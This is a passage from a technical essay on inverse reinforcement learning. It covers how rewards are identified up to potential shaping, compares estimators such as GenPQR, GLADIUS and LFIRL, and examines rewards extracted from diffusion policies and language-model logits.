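So every reward that fits the data is the log policy plus a potential-shaping term. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that the data determine the reward except for this term. For the exercising person, we can assign any two values to an unfit day and a fit day, and the formula returns a reward that produces exercise on 20% of unfit days and 60% of fit days. Setting both values to zero gives the log policy, and setting them to 2.231 and 2.925 gives the reward in which resting is worth zero.

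A normalization makes this choice. The paper allows any condition of the form

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s),$$

where $\mu$ is a reference policy and $g$ is a known number for each state. If $\mu$ always rests and $g$ is zero, this is the condition used above. The reference action may also differ from state to state, or $\mu$ may give every action equal weight, so that rewards average to zero in each state. Another normalization would change the recovered rewards, though not the behaviour they predict.

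### Classify, regress, subtract

The resulting method is called Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward, or GenPQR. It works from recorded states, actions and next states.

1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Start with a function $W(s,a)$ that is zero everywhere. For each recorded transition, compute the target
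$$\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, W(s',a').$$
Fit a new $W$ to the targets by regression, recompute the targets from it, and repeat.
3. Subtract the average of $W$ under the reference policy: $\hat r(s,a) = W(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, W(s,a') + g(s)$.

Step 2 is fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate the Q-values of a fixed policy from recordings. Here the fixed policy is $\mu$, and the reward is the log policy minus $g$. The method uses the recorded next states instead of a model of the dynamics. For continuous actions, the same steps apply with a probability density in place of the classifier.

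For the exercising person, $W$ on an unfit day converges to $-2.23$ for resting and $-4.24$ for exercising, a difference of $-2.01$, as before. The two values take dozens of passes to settle, because each pass removes only a tenth of the remaining error. But their difference is exact after two passes, again because a day of rest erases the effect of earlier choices. The reward depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so the method may need far fewer passes than the discount suggests.

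GenPQR generalizes DeepPQR, which Geng, Nassif and colleagues published in 2020. DeepPQR also starts from an estimated policy, but it requires a single anchor action. It estimates the anchor's Q-values from the transitions in which the expert took that action, fills in the other Q-values from the log probabilities, and fits one more regression to get the reward. If the expert seldom takes the anchor action, DeepPQR discards most of the data when it estimates the anchor's Q-values. GenPQR's regression uses all the transitions, and GenPQR needs no further regression to get the reward.

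### When the log policy is enough

The paper proves that the log policy is enough for comparing policies in the same environment. The proof relies on an identity that IQ-Learn also uses for its starting states. Along any path, the discounted sum of $V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is $V(s_0)$. Replacing the log policy with another reward that fits therefore adds the same amount, $V(s_0)$, to the expected total of every policy.

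For the exercising person, setting the reward for resting to zero raises the total for exercising every day from $-6.2$ to $-4.0$ and the total for resting every day from $-2.2$ to 0. Both rise by 2.2, the value of an unfit day, so resting still has the higher total.

A change in the environment ends this convenience. Under the log policy, all states have value zero whatever the dynamics are, so the reward predicts exercise on 20% and 60% of days in every possible world. If exercise began to work only half the time, the reward with resting at zero would predict the lower rates of 15% and 51% that the softmax model gives for such a person. The log policy would still predict 20% and 60%, even if exercise stopped working entirely. It is behavioural cloning written as a reward, and it transfers no better. (The same happens if the discount changes.)

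### How errors reach the reward

An error in the classifier affects the reward directly and also through the regression targets. The paper's bound separates the two steps:

$$\lVert r - \hat r \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\,\Big\{ \lVert W_{\hat\pi} - \hat W \rVert + \Big(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big) \lVert \log\pi - \log\hat\pi \rVert \Big\}.$$

The double bars denote root-mean-square errors over the expert's states and actions. $W_{\hat\pi}$ is the exact solution for the estimated policy, so the term with $\hat W$ is the regression error alone. $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of an action to the expert's. For the exercising person with resting as the anchor, it is $1/0.4 = 2.5$.

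$C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the expert's data and the reference policy cover each other. The bound requires the reference policy to keep returning to every state the expert later visits. Someone who always rests is never fit, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is infinite in the exercise example and the bound is uninformative, even though the calculation there is exact. Likewise, a manager who replaced every engine every month would never see a high mileage. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover some of the most natural anchors.

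The gap looks repairable. For the regression step, the paper uses a weaker coverage constant, which is 2.5 in the exercise example, and the same argument would work for the classifier's error. That error would then be multiplied by about 24. In the worst case, a typical error of 0.05 in the log policy would become an error of 1.2 in the reward, more than half the largest reward in the example. The multiplier grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the rewards of patient people are harder to estimate accurately.

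### GenPQR against DeepPQR

The experiments use a simulated environment from the DeepPQR work, with five-dimensional states, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an anchor action whose true reward is zero. The simulated expert follows the softmax model exactly, and the transitions are deterministic apart from random resets at the boundary. Both methods start from the same estimated policy, and each reported number is an average over 100 runs.

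| Trajectories of 10 steps | Share of anchor actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with the true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with the true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR has much lower error than DeepPQR when the data contain few anchor-action samples, but the gap mostly disappears when there are over 6,000. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, these samples fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR also ran about 30% faster.

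The policy estimate in the table came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In a wider comparison with 1,000 trajectories, replacing AIRL with plain behavioural cloning reduced GenPQR's squared error from 0.63 to 0.37 and the running time by more than four fifths. Kang's analysis helps explain why the simpler method didn't reduce accuracy. If AIRL's training converges perfectly and the dynamics are deterministic, the score it learns is the log policy, which a classifier estimates directly.

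The choice of regression mattered even more. With boosted decision trees in place of a neural network, GenPQR's error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. The tree version ran four passes of step 2 instead of eight, which may explain some of the difference. The log policy, used as the reward, reproduces the estimated policy exactly but was a poor estimate of the true reward, with an error of 3.40 and a correlation of 0.37.

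The last experiment replaced the assumption about the anchor with data. It used one dataset of states and actions and another of states and outcomes, like hospital records that omit treatments. The average outcome in each state gives $g(s)$, with the expert's own policy as $\mu$. With 20 actions and 100 outcome trajectories, this did no better than using the anchor. With 5,000 trajectories, the squared error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. The outcome data must measure the reward itself. Hospital survival records, for example, give a usable $g$ only if the physicians were trying to maximize survival.

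GenPQR's developers ran the comparison entirely in one kind of simulated environment, where the choice model is correct. The results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold.

### Fitting the choices and the Bellman equation together

Repeated regression can go wrong even with unlimited data. Kang gives an example with two states, A and B. State A always leads to B, B leads to itself, and all rewards are zero, so both states are worth zero. Suppose the regression can only assign values of $\theta$ to A and $2\theta$ to B, the discount is 0.99, and 99% of the data come from A. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the correct values. But if $\theta$ starts at 0.01, the target for A is $0.99 \times 0.02$, and the regression fits A closely because most of the data are there, so the new $\theta$ is 0.0194. Each pass multiplies the error by 1.94, so ten passes multiply it by about 760.

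Kang and colleagues avoid repeated regression by searching for the Q-values directly. Let $a_s$ be an anchor action with known reward in state $s$, let $V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, and let $\pi_Q$ be the softmax of $Q$. They minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ -\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}\{a = a_s\}\,\big( r(s,a_s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s') \mid s,a_s] - Q(s,a_s) \big)^2 \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a = a_s\}$ is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. As in IQ-Learn, the likelihood term determines only the differences between Q-values in the same state. The squared Bellman error determines their level. Neither term contains an unknown reward. The true Q-values minimize both terms at once, so nothing has to be traded off between them.

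The expected value of the next state is difficult to handle because replacing it with the value of the single next state recorded introduces the same variance bias that affects IQ-Learn's penalty. Suppose the anchor action leads with equal chance to states worth 2 and 3, and the discount is 0.9. At the true Q-values, the Bellman error is zero, but each recorded transition is off by 0.45 in one direction or the other, so the squared error averages 0.2025. The algorithm can reduce this average by moving the two state values closer together, which makes the Q-values wrong.

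GenPQR's regressions escape this bias because each pass holds the next-state values fixed while it fits new ones. Kang and colleagues have no such separation, so they estimate the bias and subtract it. A second function $\zeta(s,a)$ learns the average value of the next state, and the corrected error for one transition is

$$\big(r(s,a_s) + \gamma V_Q(s') - Q(s,a_s)\big)^2 - \gamma^2 \big(V_Q(s') - \zeta(s,a_s)\big)^2.$$

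In the example, $\zeta$ is 2.5, so the correction is $0.81 \times 0.25 = 0.2025$, and the corrected error is zero. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates two small steps:

1. Move $\zeta(s,a)$ toward the next-state values $V_Q(s')$ in a batch of recorded transitions, for all actions.
2. Move $Q$ down the gradient of the likelihood term plus the corrected Bellman error.

Finally, the method computes the reward as $\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$, using the same function $\zeta$ that removes the bias. If the dynamics are deterministic, there is no bias, and a single recorded next state is enough.

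### What GLADIUS guarantees

With $N$ observations and $T$ gradient steps, the guarantee limits the error in the Q-values to a statistical part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and an optimization part that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Halving the optimization part takes sixteen times as many steps.

The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition instead of convexity. This condition requires the objective to have a steep slope wherever it is well above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad solution. The sum of two functions that satisfy the condition need not satisfy it, but this sum does. The likelihood term provides a slope when the differences between Q-values are wrong, and the Bellman term provides one when their level is wrong.

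According to Kang's lecture note, this requires a neural network that can represent the true Q-values. Throughout training, small changes to the network's weights must also be able to adjust each of its outputs on the recorded data independently of the others. Very wide networks meet the second requirement as long as their weights stay close to their initial values. The guarantee may not apply to an ordinary network whose weights change a lot during training.

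Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem and of a version with a very large state space. They consider it most useful in large state spaces, where many standard methods fail because they must estimate transition probabilities. As with GenPQR, the evidence comes from synthetic data.

The estimated transition probabilities may still be needed later. To predict what customers would do after receiving a coupon, a company can add the coupon's effect to the recovered reward and run an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on the existing recordings. But if it redesigns the system so that actions have different consequences, it needs a model of the new dynamics.

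Like DeepPQR, GLADIUS has little data to determine the level of the Q-values when the anchor action is rare, because only observations of that action contribute to the Bellman term. The experiments with 40 actions suggest that this could matter, but they did not include GLADIUS.

### Rare actions, unvisited states and wrong policies

These methods take logarithms of probabilities, which magnifies errors about rare actions. Suppose the person exercised on only 1% of unfit days, with everything else unchanged. The reward for exercising on an unfit day would be $-5.41$. If the classifier estimated the probability at 0.5% instead, the computed reward would be $-6.11$. Over a thousand unfit days, these probabilities correspond to ten observations and five. The GenPQR experiments limited all estimated probabilities to at least 1%, which keeps the logarithms from becoming extremely negative but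 makes every rarer action look more attractive than it is.

GenPQR's guarantee for large samples contains a factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any action. Lowering $p$ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies this part of the bound by ten, which takes a hundred times as much data to offset. An analyst can at least choose a common action as the anchor, but the reward of the most common action isn't always known.

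States missing from the records cause a different problem. The data determine rewards only in states the expert reaches, but the calculation follows the reference policy, which may lead to other states. Suppose a study of physicians uses "no treatment" as the reference policy. The value of being mildly ill then depends on what happens as a patient goes untreated for months and becomes severely ill. If physicians nearly always treat severe cases, there are few records of untreated severe illness, and the regression has to extrapolate. Errors in the extrapolated values affect the computed rewards for treating mild cases, even though the records cover mild cases well. Using the expert's own policy as the reference avoids this problem but requires outcome data.

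An error in the policy estimate for one state can also distort the rewards in states where the estimate is right. If the classifier estimated the probability of exercise on unfit days as 15% instead of 20%, the reward for exercising when unfit would change from $-2.010$ to $-2.413$. The reward for exercising when fit would also change, from $-0.218$ to $-0.273$, even though the estimate of 60% for fit days is correct. The error spreads because it changes how much better a fit day appears than an unfit one.

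More data reduces such errors only if the classifier has the right inputs. On days when the person is unfit, they might exercise 35% of the time if it is dry and 5% if it is wet. If the records leave out the weather and half of those days are wet, even a perfect classifier will estimate 20%, and the method will return the reward of someone who ignores the rain. The later steps cannot reveal the mistake, because every policy that gives each action some probability has a reward that fits it perfectly. The analyst has to look for it in the classifier, for example by checking whether adding the weather improves predictions on days held back from training.

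## Reading a reward from a diffusion policy or a language model

The methods above begin by estimating the expert's policy, and for some large problems a good estimate already exists. Robotics researchers train generative models on recorded movements, and language models learn to predict the next token in human writing. Under the softmax choice model, either kind of model implies a reward. That reward is hard to compute when actions are continuous or when each state has tens of thousands of possible actions.

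### The cloned policy as its own reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, turn a cloned policy into a reward and then use that reward to improve the policy. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, which might simply choose actions at random. The softmax rule then becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big),$$

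so $\log(\pi/\mu) = Q - V$. This log ratio is itself a reward that fits the behaviour, for the same reason that the log policy is. If the reference policy for the exercising person is a coin flip, the reward on an unfit day is $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for exercising and $0.47$ for resting. On a fit day the figures are $0.18$ and $-0.22$.

The clone is already optimal for this reward, which is what "coherent" means here. Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone therefore doesn't begin by unlearning it, as it might with a poor first guess at the reward. Further training changes the clone only if the penalty is weaker than the one in the derivation. With a weaker penalty, the learner gains by returning to familiar states, because the expert's actions earn a positive reward there on average, while a clone that falls back on the reference policy in unfamiliar states earns zero.

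### The slope of the Q-values

A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to recorded actions and teach a neural network to estimate that noise. The trained policy can represent varied behaviour, such as passing an obstacle on either side, but there is no easy way to compute an action's probability density, which is needed to calculate the log ratio directly. The network does provide the slope of the log density, which is how fast the log density rises or falls as the action changes.

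Suppose that in some state the expert's steering angle follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04. Adding noise of variance 0.01 gives noisy angles with variance 0.05. When the network receives a noisy angle of 0.6, its best estimate is that a fifth of the distance from the mean, or 0.02, is noise. Dividing this estimate by the noise variance and reversing the sign gives $-2.0$, exactly the slope of the noisy angles' log density at 0.6. In general, for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

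$$\nabla_a \log p_\sigma(a \mid s) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{noise} \mid a, s]}{\sigma^2}.$$

The expert's own angles have a slope of $-2.5$ at 0.6, and the estimate approaches this figure as the noise shrinks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues built their loop-free method, LFIRL, on the link between this slope and the Q-values. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule and differentiating with respect to the action gives

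$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) = \nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla_a \log \mu(a \mid s).$$

The value $V(s)$ drops out because it does not depend on the action. If the reference policy is uniform, the last term is zero, and the Q-values have the same slope as the log policy. In the steering example, this means

$$Q(s,a) = -12.5\,(a - 0.5)^2 + b(s),$$

where $b(s)$ can be any number. Like choice frequencies, slopes leave one number per state unknown.

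The uncertainty can be larger when the expert's actions fall into separate clusters. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left nine times in ten and on the right otherwise, with the same spread on each side. The softmax model puts the left peak $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ above the right one. But few recorded actions lie between the clusters, so the low-noise slopes there are too unreliable to determine this difference. Chen and colleagues prove that a single offset is enough only within a connected region of actions where the slopes are reliable, so two separate clusters can each have their own unknown offset.

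### From slopes to a reward

LFIRL runs the following steps once each, using data from the expert and from the reference policy.

1. Train a network $\hat Q(s,a)$ whose slopes match those from the diffusion policy. A second term in the loss pushes the Q-value of each recorded action above those of slightly altered actions by a fixed margin.
2. Find the value $\hat V(s)$ for which $\exp(\hat Q - \hat V)$ averages to 1 over the reference policy's actions. This avoids an integral over all possible actions.
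3. Choose the offset $b(s)$, add it to the Q-values, and fit the state values again.
4. For each recorded transition, subtract the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, and train a reward network on the results.

The margin in the first step does not follow from the softmax model. An expert who samples steering angles around 0.5 will sometimes choose 0.6, although 0.55 has a higher Q-value. Requiring 0.6 to have a higher Q-value than nearby angles contradicts the slope that the same step tries to match. The results also depend heavily on the size of the margin. A policy trained on the recovered reward solved the smallest test maze 98% of the time with a margin of 1, compared with 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2.

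For the offset, Chen and colleagues minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat Q(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\,(\hat V(s') + b(s'))\big)^2 + \lambda_b\, b(s)^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda_b$ sets the weight of a penalty on large offsets. A further term pulls the Q-values to zero in states where the episode has ended, since no more reward can follow. They describe the squared term as enforcing consistency with the dynamics, but every choice of offset is consistent with the dynamics. Like IQ-Learn's penalty, the term only expresses a preference for small rewards. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues left the offset out, so some choice is better than none, at least on their tasks.

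### How well the loop-free method did

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three sizes of PointMaze, in which a point navigates a maze, and on three manipulation tasks. In Franka Kitchen a robot arm completes four household subtasks, in Push-T the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Adroit Hand Pen a robot hand turns a pen. They used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for Push-T and the pen, and 19 for the kitchen, and averaged the results over five runs. They compared LFIRL with methods including DRAIL and DIFO, two GAIL-style methods that use diffusion models, and CLARE, a conservative offline method.

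To check the rewards directly, they compared each one with the simulator's true reward on the same states and actions. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. The table gives the averages over the six tasks, with running times in hours for two of them.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Hours, large maze | Hours, Push-T |
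|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.62 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 13.33 | 9.50 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 7.73 | 4.05 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 6.88 | 1.57 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 5.17 | 5.30 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 3.05 | 1.95 |
| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 6.67 | 3.20 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 10.88 | 8.55 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 5.52 | 2.10 |

Chen and colleagues report a speed-up of about 2–3 times over the fastest competing method in most settings. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the speed-up ranges from 1.7 times on the large maze to 3.2 times on the small one. With a ready-made diffusion policy, it ranges from 2.1 to 4.9 times.

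The lead in correlation is harder to interpret, because correlation depends on the offset. The two rewards for the exercising person from the discussion of IQ-Learn predict identical behaviour, yet their Pearson correlation is only about 0.6. A method's correlation can therefore rise or fall by several points depending on which of several equally good rewards it recovers. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. LFIRL's Pearson correlation was highest in the large maze, at 0.84, but a policy trained on that reward solved the maze only 31% of the time, compared with 39% in the medium maze.

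LFIRL needs no new interaction during training, but it does need existing recordings of the reference policy, which limits where it applies. A simulator can easily supply random behaviour, but nobody has recordings of physicians choosing treatments at random. The choice of reference policy also affects the reward. In a separate test on three locomotion tasks, Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference with a Gaussian one from an actor network that they froze before training.

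| Task | Uniform reference, share of expert's score | Gaussian reference, share of expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 90% | 66% |
| Walker | 84% | 81% |
| Hopper | 83% | 94% |

Neither choice is best throughout, and Chen and colleagues point out that demonstrations alone do not separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

LFIRL's scores also generally fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first step learns only from actions near the recorded ones. Errors in the generative model carry over into the reward. Replacing the diffusion policy with a flow-matching model, another kind of generator, generally gave worse rewards after the same number of training passes. Chen and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, in simulators.

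### Writing as a decision process

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing can be treated as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, including any prompt, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are known and deterministic, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax of the logits gives the token probabilities, so the model is a softmax policy for writing, learned from human text.

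Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the logits as Q-values. With no discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives the reward for each token as

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s'),$$

where $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. One pass through an existing model supplies everything in this formula. Li and colleagues justify it by showing that the logits maximize IQ-Learn's objective without the penalty, which amounts to behavioural cloning, as does next-token prediction.

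As with other Q-values, the level of the logits in each state is not determined by the probabilities, so the reward for a single token is partly arbitrary. Over a whole response the state values cancel, except at the prompt:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt}).$$

The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives one response a probability of 0.02 and another 0.001, the first response's reward is higher by $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change this difference.

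Li and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between responses. For responses of $H$ tokens, the estimated probability that one response is better than another is off by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log probability. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, this bound is 0.5, half the range from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long responses unless the model is extremely accurate, even on tokens that writers almost never use.

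### How well probabilities judge responses

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with other ways of using the same model as a judge and with reward models trained on human preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judged correctly, including the two best of the trained reward models.

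| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Best other method with the same model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The logit reward's average matches that of the best trained reward model, but a large lead in chat makes up for weaker results elsewhere. It trails both trained models in maths and code, and on the hard pairs it does no better than guessing. The result is also harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained on human preferences, so its probabilities reflect more than the prediction of human writing that the theory describes.

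The reward changes easily with the model's instructions. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the model instructions suited to academic, business, literary or entertainment answers, and tested each version on all four kinds. The reward picked the right answer in 76.9% of academic pairs with the academic instructions, but in only 32.0% of the same pairs with the literary instructions. This flexibility is useful for building a judge, but it also means that the model does not contain one fixed reward that somebody could read as the aim of its writers.

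### Training on the extracted reward

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a model further. They prove that the trained model's loss compared with the expert is at most of order $H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. The corresponding limit for next-token prediction grows with $H^2$. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$, and the new limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1. To meet that condition, the language model would have to get every token's probability right to within a factor of about 2.7, in every possible text.

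What this training does is easier to see from the reward itself. Since the reward is essentially the log probability, a learner that keeps the full entropy bonus is already optimal and has nothing to learn. Suppose instead that there is a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best new policy then has

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{response}) \propto \pi(\text{response})^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

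The procedure shifts probability toward responses the model was already more likely to give. With $\beta = 1$, two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which makes the exponent 101 and, if training runs to completion, puts almost all the probability on the more likely response.

Training a language model on a reward taken from its own logits can still help. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4. In the one example they describe, the original model's answer turned into nonsense partway through, and the trained model's did not. Their table compares the trained model only with the original, so choosing likelier tokens from the original might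 give part of the same gain. Li and colleagues note that a second round of training would add nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for its own extracted reward.

### Fixing the level of the logits

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep IQ-Learn's penalty when they train language models. They minimize

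$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[ -\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s') \big)^2 \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token training objective, and the second, scaled by $\lambda$, is the square of the reward that the logits imply. A positive $\lambda$ ties the level of the logits in each state to the level in the next, and favours small token rewards. Because the current state and token determine the next state, the penalty avoids the variance bias that random dynamics cause.

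They fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model, all modest in size by current standards. The tasks were summarizing news articles and forum posts, solving school maths problems, and translating English into German. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty slightly improved task performance and more clearly increased the variety of the outputs. Each update took 4% to 44% longer on the T5 models.

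Nobody knows the true reward of the people who wrote the training texts, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard quality scores. They added up the token rewards in each response the model generated, then calculated the Spearman correlation between these totals and the quality scores.

| Task and quality score | With the penalty | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Forum summaries, single words shared with a human summary | 0.64 | $-0.05$ |
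| Forum summaries, word pairs shared with a human summary | 0.41 | $-0.04$ |
| Translation, overlap with a human translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | $-0.05$ |
| School maths, correct final answer | 0.17 | $-0.02$ |

The version with the penalty was also trained using some of the model's own outputs, which helped it distinguish them from human text. The correlations therefore mainly show that the reward tracks how closely a response resembles what a person wrote. They are lowest in maths, where the score depends only on the final number.

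The near-zero figures for ordinary training don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, who got a good judge from logits without any penalty, because the two tests make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare two responses to the same prompt, so the value of the prompt cancels. Wulfmeier and colleagues rank responses to many different prompts, so that arbitrary value affects the ranking, as do differences in length and difficulty. Their models were also smaller and had less training in following instructions. Together the results suggest that raw probabilities can rank answers to the same question but don't give a scale for comparing answers to different questions.

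### What researchers use these rewards for

One use of these rewards is to give feedback on each token, whereas human raters or answer checkers usually judge only the whole response. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover token rewards, measured relative to a baseline, from a model fine-tuned on written demonstrations, then train the model further on those rewards. They report consistent improvements over the fine-tuned models on instruction-following benchmarks. PRIME and SPRO also use differences in log probability, according to *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026). PRIME compares a reward model with a reference model, and SPRO compares the model in training with a reference model.

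These differences have the same form as the log ratio in coherent soft imitation learning. Taking the difference cancels whatever the two models share. If both models give the word "the" a probability of 0.9, its reward is zero. If fine-tuning raises another word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The reward describes what the fine-tuning data added, and its meaning depends on the choice of reference model.

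Probabilities can also replace an answer checker. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the log probability it then gives to a known reference answer. VeriFree, an alternative, uses the probability itself, which provides almost no signal when the model initially gives the answer a very low probability. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, VeriFree's reward increases by only 0.000009, while the log-probability reward increases by 2.3.

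*TOPReward* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It shows a video-language model a recording of a robot and asks whether the robot has completed its instruction. The reward comes from the probability the model assigns to the answer "True", which tends to rise during successful attempts. Putting the question in the model's usual chat format can substantially reduce the method's performance, even though the robot's behaviour is the same.

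The most direct criticism of such rewards comes from researchers who build on them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, start from the formula of Li, Xu and colleagues and object that it measures how likely a step of reasoning is, not whether the step is sound. To correct this, they sample several solutions, keep those that pass a check on the final answer, and form a consensus from them. Their reward becomes

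$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta\big[ D(s) - \gamma D(s') \big],$$

where $D(s)$ measures how far the model in training is from the consensus. They report gains of 8.5% to 14.2% in reasoning accuracy over standard rewards of this type.

However, the correction has the form of potential shaping, so if $D$ stayed fixed, the best policy would be the same as for the log probability alone, which is the signal the paper objects to. The gains more likely come from changes in $D$ during training, or from a separate part of the method that pulls the logits directly toward the consensus. The check on final answers also adds information that the original model's probabilities did not contain.

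### What token probabilities leave out about writers

Li, Xu and colleagues note that a response common in the training data gets a high reward. A common misconception can therefore score higher than its correction. They warn that a model might reward itself for false or harmful text, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

Training data also mix writers with different aims. Suppose 70% of a restaurant's reviewers set out to praise it and the other 30% to warn people away. At the start of a review, the formula returns the reward of a single writer with a mild preference for praise, of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, though none of the reviewers has that preference. Once the opening words show which kind of review it is, praise becomes either very likely or very unlikely, so the apparent preference changes within a few words even though no reviewer has changed their mind.

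The decision process also leaves out everything that happens after the text is written. Its dynamics are known exactly because each action only adds a token. But someone who writes a letter of complaint usually wants a refund, and the letter doesn't record whether they got one. If the shop began to refund only customers who enclosed a receipt, people would start to mention receipts in their letters. A reward computed from the old letters would still favour the old wording.

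## Choosing among the rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. Some rewards that fit differ from the true one only in their units, or in situations the person never encounters. Others imply the opposite preferences, which matters when someone uses the reward to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

### When the expert never errs

The ambiguity is greatest if the analyst assumes that the expert always takes the best action. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any record of behaviour, as Ng and Russell noted in 2000. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe another kind of reward that fits. If the expert has one preferred action in each state, an analyst can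 give that action a reward of 1 and every other action zero, which implies that the person wanted only to do what they did.

The softmax choice model rules out most of these. An agent with a reward of zero everywhere would choose at random, and doubling the rewards makes choices more consistent. For example, doubling rewards of 2 and 1 in a single choice raises the chance of picking the better option from 73% to 88%. But the model measures rewards in units of the person's own randomness. Doubling both the strength of a person's preferences and their randomness leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the recovered rewards don't show whether one person cares more than another.

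No choice model can identify the reward in states the expert cannot reach, because the reward there does not affect the expert's behaviour. Potential shaping is a more serious problem because it changes the reward in states the expert visits regularly.

### What unlimited data leave open

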